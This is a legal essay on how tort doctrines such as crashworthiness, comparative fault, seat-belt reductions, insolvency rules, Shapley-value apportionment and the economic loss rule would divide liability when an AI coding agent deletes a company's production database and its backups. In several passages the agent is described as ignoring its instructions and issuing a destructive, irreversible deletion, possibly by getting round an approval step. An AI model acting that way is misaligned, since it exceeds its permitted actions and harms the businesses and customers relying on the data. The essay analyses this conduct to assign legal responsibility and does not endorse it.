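Carmakers have been arguing about this kind of division since the 1960s. In February 1964, Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision drove the steering mechanism into his head. He argued that a better design would have spared him some or all of the injury, not that the steering had caused the collision. General Motors replied that it had no duty to make cars safer in a collision, because collisions were not among a car's intended uses. A federal appeals court had accepted that argument in another case in 1966.

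The court in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (Gibson, 1968) rejected it. Crashes are foreseeable whoever causes them, so a carmaker must take reasonable care to protect people in a crash. But a carmaker whose design did not cause the crash is liable only for the injury "over and above" what would probably have occurred with a sound design. Lawyers call this rule the crashworthiness doctrine and refer to the extra harm as the enhanced injury.

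A host whose backups vanish with the original data is in much the same position as General Motors. It may have had nothing to do with the agent's mistake, but customers delete things by accident, and one of the main purposes of a backup is to protect them when they do. By analogy with Larsen, the host would be liable for up to $180,000 but not for the first $20,000. The cap would not apply if the host were also at fault for the deletion itself, for instance by leaving out a delay that would have prevented any interruption, because that fault would also be a cause of the downtime.

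US courts have disagreed about who should lose when the evidence cannot separate the harm a safeguard would have prevented from the rest. *Jahn v. Hyundai Motor Company* (Appel, 2009) sets out the dispute. A driver ran a stop sign in Clinton, Iowa, and hit Glen Jahn's Hyundai, whose airbag allegedly failed to inflate. Under one line of cases, Jahn would have had to prove how badly he would have been hurt with a working airbag, and his claim against Hyundai would have failed if he could not. Under the other, he would have had to prove only that the defect made his injuries worse, and Hyundai would have been liable for all his injuries if nobody could separate the extra harm.

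Iowa's Supreme Court chose the second approach, also found in section 16 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. One reason for the second approach is that the first can require the impossible. In *Mitchell v. Volkswagenwerk*, for example, the claimant was left paraplegic and argued that his injury could not be divided between the driver and the carmaker.

In the database case, if the evidence does not show what the deletion would have cost with a backup, the first approach deprives the claimant of 180,000 dollars that the host should have helped to pay. The second makes the host answerable for an extra 20,000 dollars of loss that it did not cause. The second mistake is much smaller, and the host can often avoid it, because it knows how long a restoration takes and can time one. Schachtman Law criticizes courts for coming to demand "reasonable certainty" from defendants when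 they once accepted a rough estimate. That criticism has some force in cases about polluted streams and damaged lungs, but a company's sales records and a test restoration should usually support a decent estimate of the cost of a few hours' downtime.

### Whether the agent's error reduces what the host pays

Suppose the evidence does separate the 180,000 dollars, and one of the software company's customers suffered the loss and sues only the host. The host may want to share liability with whoever was at fault for the deletion. Courts in crashworthiness cases have disagreed on the equivalent question of whether a carmaker can reduce its liability for the enhanced injury by citing the fault that caused the crash.

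*D'Amario v. Ford Motor Company* (Supreme Court of Florida, 2001) began when a car hit a tree and caught fire. Clifford Harris, a 15-year-old passenger, lost three limbs. His friend had been driving, allegedly drunk and too fast. Harris and his mother sued Ford only for the burns, which they blamed on a faulty switch that let the fuel pump keep running. Ford attributed the fire to the oil pan and all the harm to the driver, and the jury found for Ford.

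Florida's Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that the driver's fault in causing the crash should not ordinarily count in a claim for the enhanced injury. The court compared Ford to a doctor who treats an accident victim badly. The doctor cannot reduce the damages by proving that the patient caused the accident, because treating injured people is a doctor's job. The court also worried that evidence of the driver's drunkenness would distract jurors from whether the car was defective.

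Most US courts that have considered the question disagree with *D'Amario*, and in 2011 Florida's legislature passed a retroactive statute to overrule it. The current text, in the Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026), requires a jury in an enhanced-injury case to consider the fault of "all persons who contributed to the accident". Each defendant generally pays only its own percentage of the damages.

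In the database case, the 2001 rule would make the host pay the customer the full 180,000 dollars, however careless the agent provider had been. Under the 2011 rule, the host would pay 90,000 dollars if a jury found it and the agent provider equally responsible for that part of the loss. The customer would have to recover the rest from the agent provider, which might be insolvent or protected by another rule.

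The Florida court had a respectable policy argument. It had earlier refused to let a shop with poor security reduce its liability by blaming the gunman who shot a customer, because the security was meant to protect customers from gunmen. Similarly, a backup is meant to protect data from careless deletion. But the shooting was a deliberate crime. The agent provider in this example is another careless business that could have prevented the loss, and it should have a reason to prevent the next one.

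The 2001 rule is also hard to reconcile with the ordinary view of causation. A Delaware judge had pointed out that if a crash is not a cause of the enhanced injury, the victim should not be able to recover for that injury from the careless driver either. Florida avoided that result by keeping the first wrongdoer liable for everything, including later medical negligence. Who paid could therefore depend on whom the customer sued, because the agent provider's carelessness would count as a cause of the $180,000 loss in a suit against the provider but not in a suit against the host.

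Supporters of the 2001 rule feared that juries would otherwise let carmakers off. Robert Reichert, whose 1982 article the Florida court followed, argued that carmakers in these cases are never at fault for the crash, so the fault of a driver who was wholly to blame for it would always outweigh the carmaker's. But juries can weigh more than fault for the crash. Under the Iowa statute in Jahn's case, they consider both how each party behaved and how closely that behaviour was connected to the damage. A host that advertised backups but stored them where one command would destroy them could still receive a large share of the fault.

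Iowa's rule combines the two ideas better than either Florida rule. It limits the carmaker's liability to the enhanced injury where the evidence can separate it, and then compares everyone's fault for that injury. In the database case, a host responsible only for the backups would owe at most 180,000 dollars, and its share of that amount would depend on the agent's error as well as its own.

### Claimants without a seat belt

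Even under *D'Amario*, a carmaker could raise a claimant's own carelessness as a defense if that carelessness contributed to the enhanced injury. A deployer's failure to keep its own copy of its data is carelessness of that kind. If the deployer sues its suppliers, they will say that it could have prevented $180,000 of the loss.

English courts have a settled approach to damages for people injured while not wearing a seat belt. In the Court of Appeal's 1975 decision in *Froom v Butcher*, Lord Denning reasoned that the bad driver caused the accident and was "a prime cause of the whole of the damage", but that an injured person without a belt must bear some share. He suggested reducing damages by 25 per cent if a belt would have prevented the injury altogether and by 15 per cent if it would have made the injury considerably less severe. There is no reduction if the belt would have made no difference,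 as *Pearson v Anwar* repeats.

Mr Froom's case suggests reducing only the part of the loss that a backup would have prevented. A seat belt would have prevented his head and chest injuries but not his broken finger, so Lord Denning applied the 25 per cent reduction only to the head and chest injuries and accepted an overall reduction of 20 per cent. If the downtime is treated like the finger, the 25 per cent applies to 180,000 of the 200,000 dollars lost. That takes off 45,000 dollars and leaves the deployer with 155,000. Because a backup would have made the deletion much less costly but not harmless, 15 per cent might instead be taken off the whole loss, leaving 170,000 dollars, but this would not separate the downtime from the loss a backup would have prevented.

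The defendant has to prove that the precaution would have worked. According to Thompsons' *seatbelts and contributory negligence*, the defendant in *Stanton v Collinson* (2010) got no reduction in damages because the engineering evidence did not establish that a belt would have helped enough. An agent provider would similarly need to show that a reasonable deployer's backup would have been recent, complete and out of the agent's reach.

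American states differ widely on whether to reduce an injured driver's damages for not wearing a seat belt. An Illinois statute prevents any reduction. Wisconsin allows one but caps it at 15 per cent of the damages caused by not wearing the belt. In *Spier v. Barker* (1974), New York's highest court held that a claimant could not recover for injuries that a belt would have prevented. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that juries may consider the failure to wear a belt when they assign percentages of responsibility. The table applies these rules by analogy to a deployer that sues an agent provider for the hypothetical 200,000 dollars. It assumes that the provider was at fault and that the deployer's only fault was having no backup.

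| Seat-belt rule | Reduction | Deployer recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | None | 200,000 dollars |
| Wisconsin | At most 27,000 dollars | At least 173,000 dollars |
| England, applied to the preventable part | 45,000 dollars | 155,000 dollars |
| New York | 180,000 dollars | 20,000 dollars |
| Texas | Depends on the jury's percentages | Depends on the jury's percentages |

New York's rule wrongly subtracts the whole preventable loss from the claimant's damages, even though the defendant's carelessness also caused that loss. The court relied on mitigation, the principle that an injured person cannot recover for harm that reasonable steps would have avoided. Mitigation normally concerns what people do after an injury, so the court had to stretch it to cover a failure to fasten a seat belt beforehand. Crane's weekend of rebuilding bookings from payment records was mitigation in the ordinary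 sense. A company's failure to make a backup months earlier fits better under contributory negligence, which lets a court divide responsibility for the $180,000.

### Relying on the host's backups

A court should be more cautious about borrowing the English percentages than about borrowing the method of applying them only to the preventable loss. According to Solicitors Journal's *Road traffic update*, the Court of Appeal has since regarded Lord Denning's guidance as binding. A fixed percentage saves a lot of argument about seat belts because they are nearly identical and everyone knows how to use one, but backups vary in how often they run, where they are and whether anyone has tested them. Someone without a belt is also mainly risking their own safety, whereas a software company without a backup is risking its customers' records. The agent provider's fault may differ too, because a provider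 that overlooked an obscure way round its approval step may have been much less careless than a typical bad driver.

The customers are more like the child in *Jones v Wilkins*, whose mother held her on her lap under a shared seat belt. The careless driver sought a contribution from the adults responsible for the child, and the courts made them bear 25 per cent. The child had done nothing wrong. Similarly, if the 200,000 dollars were a rental firm's loss, the software company's missing backup would affect how the companies at fault shared the bill, but it would be no reason to reduce the firm's damages. The firm was paying someone else to keep its bookings, which counts against any argument by a supplier that the firm should have exported them itself.

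A deployer that used its host's backups falls between these positions because it took a precaution, but the precaution failed. It resembles Maria Nash, whose family's case the Florida court decided together with *D'Amario*. A drunk driver hit her car, and she died of head injuries that her family blamed on a defective seat belt. If the belt failed, the carmaker was responsible for the failure, and it would be odd to treat Nash as if she had not bothered to wear one.

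Whether that comparison helps a deployer depends on what it could reasonably believe about the backups. A small shop that pays for "automatic daily backups" has little reason to ask which disk they are on. If the host never explained that deleting the database would delete them too, the shop was probably not careless, and the host and anyone at fault for the deletion should bear the 180,000 dollars. PocketOS, a software company whose host, Railway, had warned of this danger, would find it hard to avoid some reduction in what it could recover. But Railway chose where to store the backups and could have removed the danger for all its customers, so even if PocketOS relied on the backups unreasonably, it should not bear all of the preventable loss.

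## Assigning percentages to a loss that cannot be divided

When a loss would not have happened without the carelessness of each of several companies, courts cannot use causation to decide how much each should pay. A host that left out a deletion delay and an agent provider that left out an approval step may each be a but-for cause of the entire loss. Courts therefore use comparative responsibility, which assigns a percentage of the loss to each party at fault, including a careless claimant.

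### What the percentages compare

Section 8 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability directs US courts to consider two factors. One is the nature of each party's risky conduct, including whether the party knew about the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The other is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. British courts consider much the same factors, which they call blameworthiness and causative potency.

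Judges applying these factors to the same accident can reach very different percentages, as they did in *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015), a Scottish case that went to the UK Supreme Court. A 13-year-old girl got off a school minibus on an unlit road at dusk, stepped out from behind it and ran into the path of a car. The driver was doing about 50 mph, had not slowed down for the bus and did not see her until he hit her. At a reasonable speed he would have missed her. The trial judge put 90 percent of the responsibility on the girl. An appeal court reduced her share to 70 percent, and the Supreme Court, by three votes to two, reduced it to 50 percent.

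The girl's step into the road resembles an active failure, and the driver's speed resembles a latent condition, because it did no harm until she stepped out. One witness told the police that the girl was 100 percent responsible. Lord Hodge, who dissented from the final figure but agreed that 90 percent was too high, observed that the eyewitnesses seemed to have focused on the immediate circumstances. A jury that hears how an agent destroyed a database in nine seconds could easily focus on the immediate circumstances too.

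Lord Reed, writing for the majority, thought the driver's conduct had played at least as large a part as the girl's, since the accident would not have happened without both. He contrasted the case with one in which a pedestrian stepped directly in front of a car travelling at a reasonable speed and bore 70 percent of the responsibility. By analogy, whoever was at fault for the agent's command could fairly bear most of the responsibility if the host had taken nearly every precaution, but not if it had taken hardly any.

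He also pointed out that the British statute refers to responsibility for the damage, not for the accident, so a missing seat belt or a missing backup can count.

Lord Reed accepted that no apportionment is "demonstrably correct", which is why appeal courts intervene only when a figure falls outside the range of reasonable disagreement. A claimant with a $200,000 loss would recover $20,000 at the trial judge's figure, $60,000 at the appeal court's and $100,000 at the Supreme Court's, even though nobody disputed the facts by the end.

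### Applying the factors to each company

The table sets out the main arguments about the four companies in the PocketOS case.

| Company | For a larger share | For a smaller share |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | It left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent separate backup, although it was looking after other firms' records | It says it did not know what the token could do, and Railway's design steered customers towards the wrong kind |
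| Railway | It had protected dashboard deletions since August 2025 but not deletions through the API, and another customer had lost a database that way on 13 April | It carried out a valid command, had warned customers about backups and eventually recovered the data |
| Cursor | Its product ran the command, and it had advertised protection against destructive actions | PocketOS may have switched approvals off, and people often approve dangerous commands anyway |
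| Anthropic | Its model made the wrong guess, and the same tendency could harm many other customers | Nobody has identified a careless step in the training, and Anthropic controlled neither the token nor the backups |

Anthropic would receive no percentage unless a claimant proved it was careless. The same is true of the others, but the evidence against PocketOS and Railway is much stronger.

Between those two, awareness of the risk counts heavily against Railway. *Stapley v Gypsum Mines*, which Lord Reed discusses, involved two miners whose employer had ordered them to bring down a dangerous roof and to stay out from under it until they had. They gave up on the roof, and one of them went to work beneath it and died. The House of Lords raised his share of the responsibility from 50 to 80 percent because both men had been at fault until then, but only he had entered the dangerous area. Railway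 did nothing so reckless, but it had identified the danger of mistaken deletions and fixed only one of the two routes.

Canadian judges have tried to list what makes one party more blameworthy than another. Alexi's *Factors for assessing relative degrees of fault* reproduces a list from British Columbia that includes the nature of the duty, the number of careless acts, their timing and any deliberate departure from safety rules. The party that was careless first is usually more at fault than one whose carelessness resulted from the first party's. If PocketOS exposed the token partly because Railway had not made clear what the token could do, this also favours a larger share for Railway, though it does not explain why PocketOS lacked a recent backup.

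How far a party fell below the standard of reasonable care also matters. According to Case Briefs Co's *Lasley v. Combined Transport, Inc*, an appeals court wanted jurors to hear that a driver had been drunk because this showed how far she had fallen below that standard. A company with a three-month-old backup has fallen less far below it than a company that never made one.

On the public evidence, Railway's share should be at least as large as PocketOS's, because Railway knew more about the danger and could have removed it for every customer at once. A judge who gave more weight to PocketOS's two separate omissions and to its direct relationship with the rental firms would not be clearly wrong.

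Suppose a jury assigns 40 percent of the responsibility for the hypothetical $200,000 loss to the deployer, 35 percent to the host and 25 percent to the agent provider, and finds that the developer took reasonable care. Suppose also that the deployer had both exposed a powerful token and failed to keep a backup. All three companies then helped cause the deletion itself, so one set of percentages can cover the whole loss.

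### Why the agent gets no percentage

A jury might want to put half the responsibility on the agent, since it chose the command. US courts have faced a similar problem with criminals who will never pay. In a case about a guest murdered at a motel with lax security, Indiana's Supreme Court held that jurors must consider the killer's intentional acts as well as the motel owner's negligence, although the killer was not a party to the lawsuit (Indiana Courts, 2013). The trial judge had refused the guest's estate an instruction, reproduced by FindLaw, that would have made the owner answer for the killer's actions too if the owner should have foreseen them.

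Dividing a loss by percentages can drastically reduce compensation. *The End Game of Tort Reform* (Bublick, 2003) describes a Nebraska county whose sheriff's department did nothing to protect Teena Brandon after Brandon reported a rape. The rapists then murdered Brandon. The trial court assigned the murderers 85 percent of an $80,000 award for non-economic harm, which left the county owing $17,361 in total, including some economic damages. Nebraska's Supreme Court reversed that division because state law did not allow courts to compare negligence with intentional wrongs. Bublick argues that such comparisons can quietly cancel the duty to protect people that a court has just recognised.

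There is less reason to assign a percentage of fault to an agent than to the murderers. They were people who had committed a wrong, and Brandon's family could in principle sue them. Suppose a jury assigned the agent 50 percent and halved everyone else's share. If each company paid only its own percentage, the host would owe $35,000 instead of $70,000, and the customer would lose $100,000 even if all three companies were solvent.

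The agent's error should instead affect the share of any company whose carelessness allowed it. If the agent provider failed to add a reasonable approval step, the error is why that failure mattered. If nobody was at fault for the error, it should receive no percentage, much as dry weather that helps a fire spread receives none. The remaining shares must then grow proportionally to total 100 percent. Without the provider's 25 percent, the deployer would bear 40/75 of the loss, or $106,667, and the host 35/75, or $93,333.

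Percentages are based on a comparison of each party's fault, so a developer that was not at fault is assigned no share of the loss. The host may still object that it is paying for a mistake made by someone else's software.

### When one company cannot pay

Suppose the $200,000 loss falls on one of the deployer's customers, who is not at fault and wins against all three companies, but the deployer is insolvent. The deployer's 40 percent share is $80,000, and the rule the court applies determines who bears that part of the loss.

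Under several liability, each company pays only its own percentage. The customer collects $70,000 from the host and $50,000 from the agent provider, a total of $120,000, and loses the other $80,000.

Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the whole $200,000 from either solvent company. The company that pays may then claim contribution, which means making the other liable companies pay their shares. If the host pays the customer and can recover only the provider's own 25 percent, it gets back $50,000 and loses $150,000, much more than its percentage suggests. The provider would be in a similar position if the customer collected from it instead.

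Reallocation avoids that result by dividing the insolvent company's share among the others in proportion to their percentages. The host's 35 percent and the provider's 25 percent add up to 60 percent, so the host bears 35/60 of the total and the provider 25/60.

| Rule | Customer collects | Host finally pays | Agent provider finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $120,000 | $70,000 | $50,000 |
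| Joint and several, with contribution limited to the provider's own percentage | $200,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several, with reallocation | $200,000 | $116,667 | $83,333 |

Under English law, companies that cause the same damage are generally each liable for all of it. A 1978 statute governs how they share the cost among themselves, and courts applying it can take a party's insolvency into account. The rules vary among American states. Florida once had joint and several liability, and a 1987 case became a popular argument against it. A visitor was hurt at Disney World when her fiancé's car hit hers on a racing attraction. The jury found the fiancé 85 percent at fault, the visitor 14 percent and Disney 1 percent, and Disney had to pay 86 percent of the damages.

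It seems unfair to make a company that is 1 percent at fault pay nearly everything, but several liability is also unfair, in a less visible way. Without the host's fault, none of the $200,000 would have been lost, and its share is 35 percent only because two other companies were careless too. If a fourth careless company joined the chain, the host's percentage would probably fall, even though the host had been no more careful. If that fourth company were insolvent, the customer would recover less than if only three companies had been careless.

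Reallocation handles this best when the customer is blameless. It protects the customer from a risk that the careless companies helped create, without leaving the bill with whichever company the customer happened to pursue. But it works only if somebody can pay, and a contractual cap on a supplier's liability can leave a gap much like an insolvency does.

### When the deployer is the claimant

Now suppose the deployer is solvent, suffers the $200,000 loss itself, and sues the host and the agent provider. Its damages fall by 40 percent, its share of the responsibility, but some legal systems go further.

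Pure comparative fault reduces the damages by the claimant's percentage of fault, however large, so the deployer recovers 60 percent, or $120,000. Most American states add a threshold, often called a 50 percent bar, at which the claimant recovers nothing. The threshold is 50 percent in some states and just above 50 percent in others. At 40 percent, the deployer could normally still recover damages, but Wisconsin compares the claimant's fault with each defendant's separately. The deployer would recover nothing there, because its 40 percent exceeds the host's 35 and the provider's 25.

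The oldest rule, contributory negligence, survives in a few American jurisdictions, including Alabama and Maryland. It defeats a claim if the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the loss. In England, contributory negligence now only reduces the damages.

| Rule | Deployer 40 percent at fault | Deployer 55 percent at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $120,000 | $90,000 |
| 50 percent bar, comparing the deployer with both suppliers together | $120,000 | Nothing |
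| Wisconsin's bar, comparing it with each supplier | Nothing | Nothing |
| Contributory negligence as a complete defence | Nothing | Nothing |

A threshold works badly when the percentages are imprecise. If a deployer can't recover anything once its share of fault exceeds 50 percent, it recovers $100,000 at 50 percent and nothing at 51, and no judge can reliably tell those apart. Under that rule, the Scottish girl would have recovered nothing at the first two courts' figures and half her damages at the third court's.

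Courts developed an exception to the complete defence in the 19th century. Open Casebook's *Contributory and Comparative Fault* includes an English case in which the defendant's wagon ran down a donkey that its owner had left on a highway. The owner could still recover because the defendant could have avoided the animal by taking proper care. The doctrine, which Americans call last clear chance, would rarely help a deployer whose database disappeared in nine seconds, because nobody at the host or the agent provider had a realistic chance to react.

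Insolvency can also hurt a deployer that sues. If the agent provider cannot pay its $50,000, the deployer recovers only $70,000 under several liability. Reallocation would split the unpaid $50,000 between the deployer and the host in a ratio of 40 to 35. The host would pay another $23,333, bringing the deployer's recovery to $93,333. It makes sense for the deployer to absorb part of the shortfall because it was also at fault.

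The deployer's percentage need not be the same in both lawsuits. Lord Reed explained that comparing a defendant with a careless claimant is "not comparing like with like", because the defendant has breached a duty to somebody else while the claimant has failed to look after its own interests. A deployer that loses its customers' records has let down people who relied on it. If it loses only its own sales reports, the same missing backup seems less blameworthy, and 40 percent could be too high.

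### Two attempts to calculate responsibility

Judges and juries produce such different figures that a formula is attractive. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to measure how responsible each of several causes is, and economists have tried to work out how much each party should pay.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each cause a score of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch before a given vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those six voters scores 1.

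The agent's error, the broad token, the missing confirmation step and the missing backup are all but-for causes of the $200,000 database loss, so each scores 1, as in the 6–5 election. The scores add up to 4, and scaling them to add up to 1 merely gives each cause a quarter. A court therefore cannot use the measure to decide how to divide the loss.

It does distinguish the case of the missing alert and the empty rota, where neither safeguard would have worked without the other. Each omission becomes decisive only if one other fact changes, so each scores 1/2.

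The measure is more useful for engineers. An agent might make a mistake when a narrow token, an effective confirmation step and a backup are all in place. Each safeguard then scores 1/3 for the survival of the data, because the other two would have to fail before the data's survival depended on it. Chockler and Halpern suggest using such low scores as a sign that a system can tolerate faults.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which takes account of what somebody knew or should have known. It is a person's average responsibility score across the situations they should have considered possible, weighted by probability. Suppose the host should have seen a 10 percent chance that its missing delay would be decisive in a customer's loss, and the agent provider should have seen a 2 percent chance that its missing approval step would be. Their blame scores would be 0.10 and 0.02.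 This measure comes closer to the legal question, but it ignores what each precaution would have cost. They acknowledge that their definitions also leave out a person's intentions and alternative actions, which a court would have to consider.

The other approach starts from the amount of money each cause adds to the loss. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way for people to divide what they had produced together. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies it to wrongdoers who have caused a loss together. The method adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one increases the loss when added. A cause's share is its average increase across all the orders.

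In the database case, the agent's error, the broad token and the missing confirmation step together cause $20,000 of downtime, and the lack of a backup raises the total loss to $200,000. Correcting any one of the first three factors would have prevented the entire loss.

Four causes can be ordered in 24 ways. The missing backup adds $180,000 to the loss in the 6 orders where it comes last and nothing in the other 18, so its share is 6/24 of $180,000, or $45,000.

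The broad token also comes last in 6 of the 24 orders, and adds the full $200,000 in each. In 2 others it comes third, just before the missing backup, and adds $20,000. Its share is (6 × $200,000 + 2 × $20,000) / 24, or about $51,667. The same calculation gives the agent's error and the missing confirmation step the same share each, and the four shares add up to $200,000.

Dividing each part of the loss equally among the causes necessary for it gives the same figures more quickly. All four causes were necessary for the $180,000, so each receives a quarter, or $45,000. Only three were necessary for the $20,000, so each of those three receives another $6,667.

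The division depends on how the causes are described. The broad token and the missing confirmation step could be treated as one failure, namely that the host let anyone with a valid token delete anything immediately. If a court merges them, three causes remain, two of which share the $20,000, while all three share the $180,000.

| Cause | Share with four causes | Share with three causes |
|---|---|---|
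| Agent's error | $51,667 | $70,000 |
| Broad token | $51,667 | Merged with the missing confirmation step |
| No confirmation step | $51,667 | $70,000 for the merged cause |
| No backup | $45,000 | $60,000 |

A host responsible for both the token and the confirmation step would pay $103,333 if they count as two design failures and $70,000 if they count as one, even though the incident is the same. The host's lawyers would argue for one failure, and everybody else's would argue for two. The British Columbia judges' reference to the number of careless acts invites the same argument, although a judge, unlike a formula, can recognize that two acts are really one.

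Counting companies instead of causes removes this difficulty, and Ferey and Dehez treat the wrongdoers as the units. But then the result depends on how the companies are organised. Suppose the host is at fault for the deletion, the deployer only for the backup, and one company both trained the model and sold the agent. The host pays $70,000. If two separate companies had done those jobs and both were careless, the host would pay $51,667 for the same conduct and the same customer loss.

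Shapley's method suits some other lawsuits better. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* recommends it for companies that have fixed prices together. Each cartel member is a natural unit, and an economist can try to estimate what prices would have been without it. No similar fact determines whether a host's software had one flaw or two.

Ferey and Dehez defend the method because its shares always add up to the loss and parties who contributed equally pay equally. They recognise that equal treatment is wrong if one party was much more at fault, so they let a judge weight the parties differently. Their example is *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs Webb, who had a leg weakened by polio, fell on a badly maintained forecourt belonging to the bank, her employer. A hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her claim for £165,953 and sought contribution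 from the trust. The Court of Appeal made the bank bear all of the £53,945 that came from the fall alone and 25% of the £112,008 that came from the amputation. The bank therefore paid £81,947 in total and the trust £84,006.

The same two steps would change the figures in the database case if the deployer's only fault was the missing backup. The host and the agent provider would divide the $20,000 of downtime in the ratio 35 to 25, and all three companies would divide the $180,000 by the original percentages. The deployer would bear $72,000, the host $74,667 and the agent provider $53,333.

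But the division depends mostly on the weights, which the formula does not supply. Ferey and Dehez consider a division unobjectionable if no group of wrongdoers pays less than the harm it would have caused alone or more than the harm it added. In this example, that lets the deployer pay anything from nothing to $180,000. They prove that every division meeting these conditions results from some set of weights. The mathematics can therefore rule out an inconsistent award, such as charging the deployer $190,000 for a missing backup, but choosing the percentages remains the problem Lord Reed described.

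A fair division also may not give each company the right incentive. If every party had to pay the full amount that its own care would have saved, the payments would be $200,000 for each of three causes and $180,000 for the fourth, or $780,000 in total. Ferey and Dehez reject such overpayment as unfair and accept that their method may not minimise the cost of accidents.

### How people divide blame

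Some of jurors' intuitions resemble these formulas, even though jurors do not use them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence (2017)* describes experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which groups played a game that involved counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how much responsibility participants gave each member better than either a simple but-for test or a model based on how far each member's count was from the right answer. This is some evidence that people care about how close a contribution came to being decisive, but it doesn't help predict how they would judge the database case, where every cause is decisive.

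The best-known recent verdict on shared human and machine error is *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida case about a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had reached for his phone before the crash. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and the driver 67 percent. According to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report, Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

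The jury thus ordered Tesla to pay far more than the driver's share of the damages, even though it found Tesla less responsible. The compensation figures imply that the driver's 67 percent was worth roughly $87 million. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish, do not follow the percentages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That does not follow, because a company can be a minor cause of an accident and still have behaved very badly, though whether Tesla did is disputed.

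The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and three state attorneys general have asked the appeals court to cancel the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $129 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which filed a brief for Tesla in July 2026, lists the appeal as pending (*Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026).

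One verdict cannot establish how juries generally treat automation, but a 2020 experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues is consistent with it. Participants considered hypothetical crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, but when both did, they blamed the machine less than the human. If jurors treat coding agents the same way, they may assign too much responsibility to a deployer whose staff failed to stop the agent and too little to the agent provider. The comparison is imperfect because nobody at PocketOS was sharing control with the agent when it sent its command.

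In another experiment, Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues found in 2015 that when an outcome requires two people's acts, people see one person's act as less of a cause if the other's breaks a norm. The effect disappeared when either act would have been enough by itself. In the database case, the agent's error and the missing safeguards were all necessary for the loss, so the effect should apply. The host therefore has an incentive to emphasize that the agent ignored its instructions, and the agent provider to emphasize that the backups were lost along with the data.

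This could lead a jury to count the same fault twice. A shocking fault by one company properly raises its percentage because the company is more blameworthy, and the others' percentages fall because the total must be 100. If the same fault also makes the others' omissions seem less like causes of the loss, their shares fall again, although the loss depended on those omissions just as much as before. A judge could reduce the risk by asking jurors to decide what each omission caused before they hear any argument about percentages.

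## Contract terms and the economic loss rule

Negligence claims over deleted data often fail before a jury can divide the loss by percentages. Because nobody was hurt and no tangible property was damaged, a court may treat the loss as purely financial, which negligence law seldom compensates. The companies' contracts then exclude or cap most of the remaining liability.

### Why negligence law seldom pays for financial loss

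Under the economic loss rule, a careless party generally does not have to pay for financial loss unless the loss results from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors digging up a road cut the power cable supplying a factory. The factory's owner recovered for the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on it, but not for the profit on four more batches it could have melted if the power had stayed on.

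One reason for the rule is that financial losses spread much further than physical ones. A deleted booking database disrupts rental firms, then their drivers, then the hotels where the drivers would have stayed. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The other reason is that people who do business together can decide in advance who bears a financial risk.

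That second reason is much stronger against a deployer suing its host than against a rental firm that never dealt with the host, but US courts often apply the rule to both. In *Hou-Tex v. Landmark Graphics*, a Texas case from 2000, an oil company drilled a well in the wrong place because of a bug in software that its geological contractor had licensed. The oil company had no contract with the software's maker, but the court rejected its negligence claim because allowing it would have upset how the contracts along the chain allocated risk.

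English law is more favourable to the deployer. Since *Henderson v Merrett* (1995), a claimant who has a contract with the defendant can often sue in negligence too, unless the contract excludes it. An English deployer's main concern would therefore be its host's terms, while a rental firm would be concerned mainly with the economic loss rule.

### Whether deleted data counts as property

If deleted records count as damaged property, like the spoiled metal, the claimant can recover the losses that follow from their destruction. English law gives little support for treating records this way. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that a company could not keep a customer's electronic database as security for an unpaid bill, because nobody can physically possess a database. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 allows courts to recognise property in things that are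 neither physical objects nor legal claims, without listing them. Crypto-tokens are the obvious candidates. A booking record is a weaker candidate because anyone can copy it without depriving its owner of it.

A claimant could argue instead that deletion alters the disk. The Court of Appeal accepted that reasoning in a 1991 criminal case against a hacker. But the disk belongs to the host or the host's supplier, and a claimant normally has to own or possess the thing that was damaged.

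American courts have disagreed about whether losing data counts as property damage, mostly in disputes over insurance policies. A federal court in Arizona held in 2000 that a power cut had physically damaged computers by wiping their programming. A federal appeals court held in 2003 that data is not tangible property. New York's highest court has treated electronic records like paper ones since 2007, but only for conversion. Conversion means deliberately taking control of someone else's property, so the ruling does not help against a host that was only careless.

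The distinction is hard to defend. If a careless contractor burned a rental firm's paper ledger, the firm would have a claim for damaged property, although it would have lost the same bookings. But a claimant whose case depends on data being property takes a considerable risk in either country.

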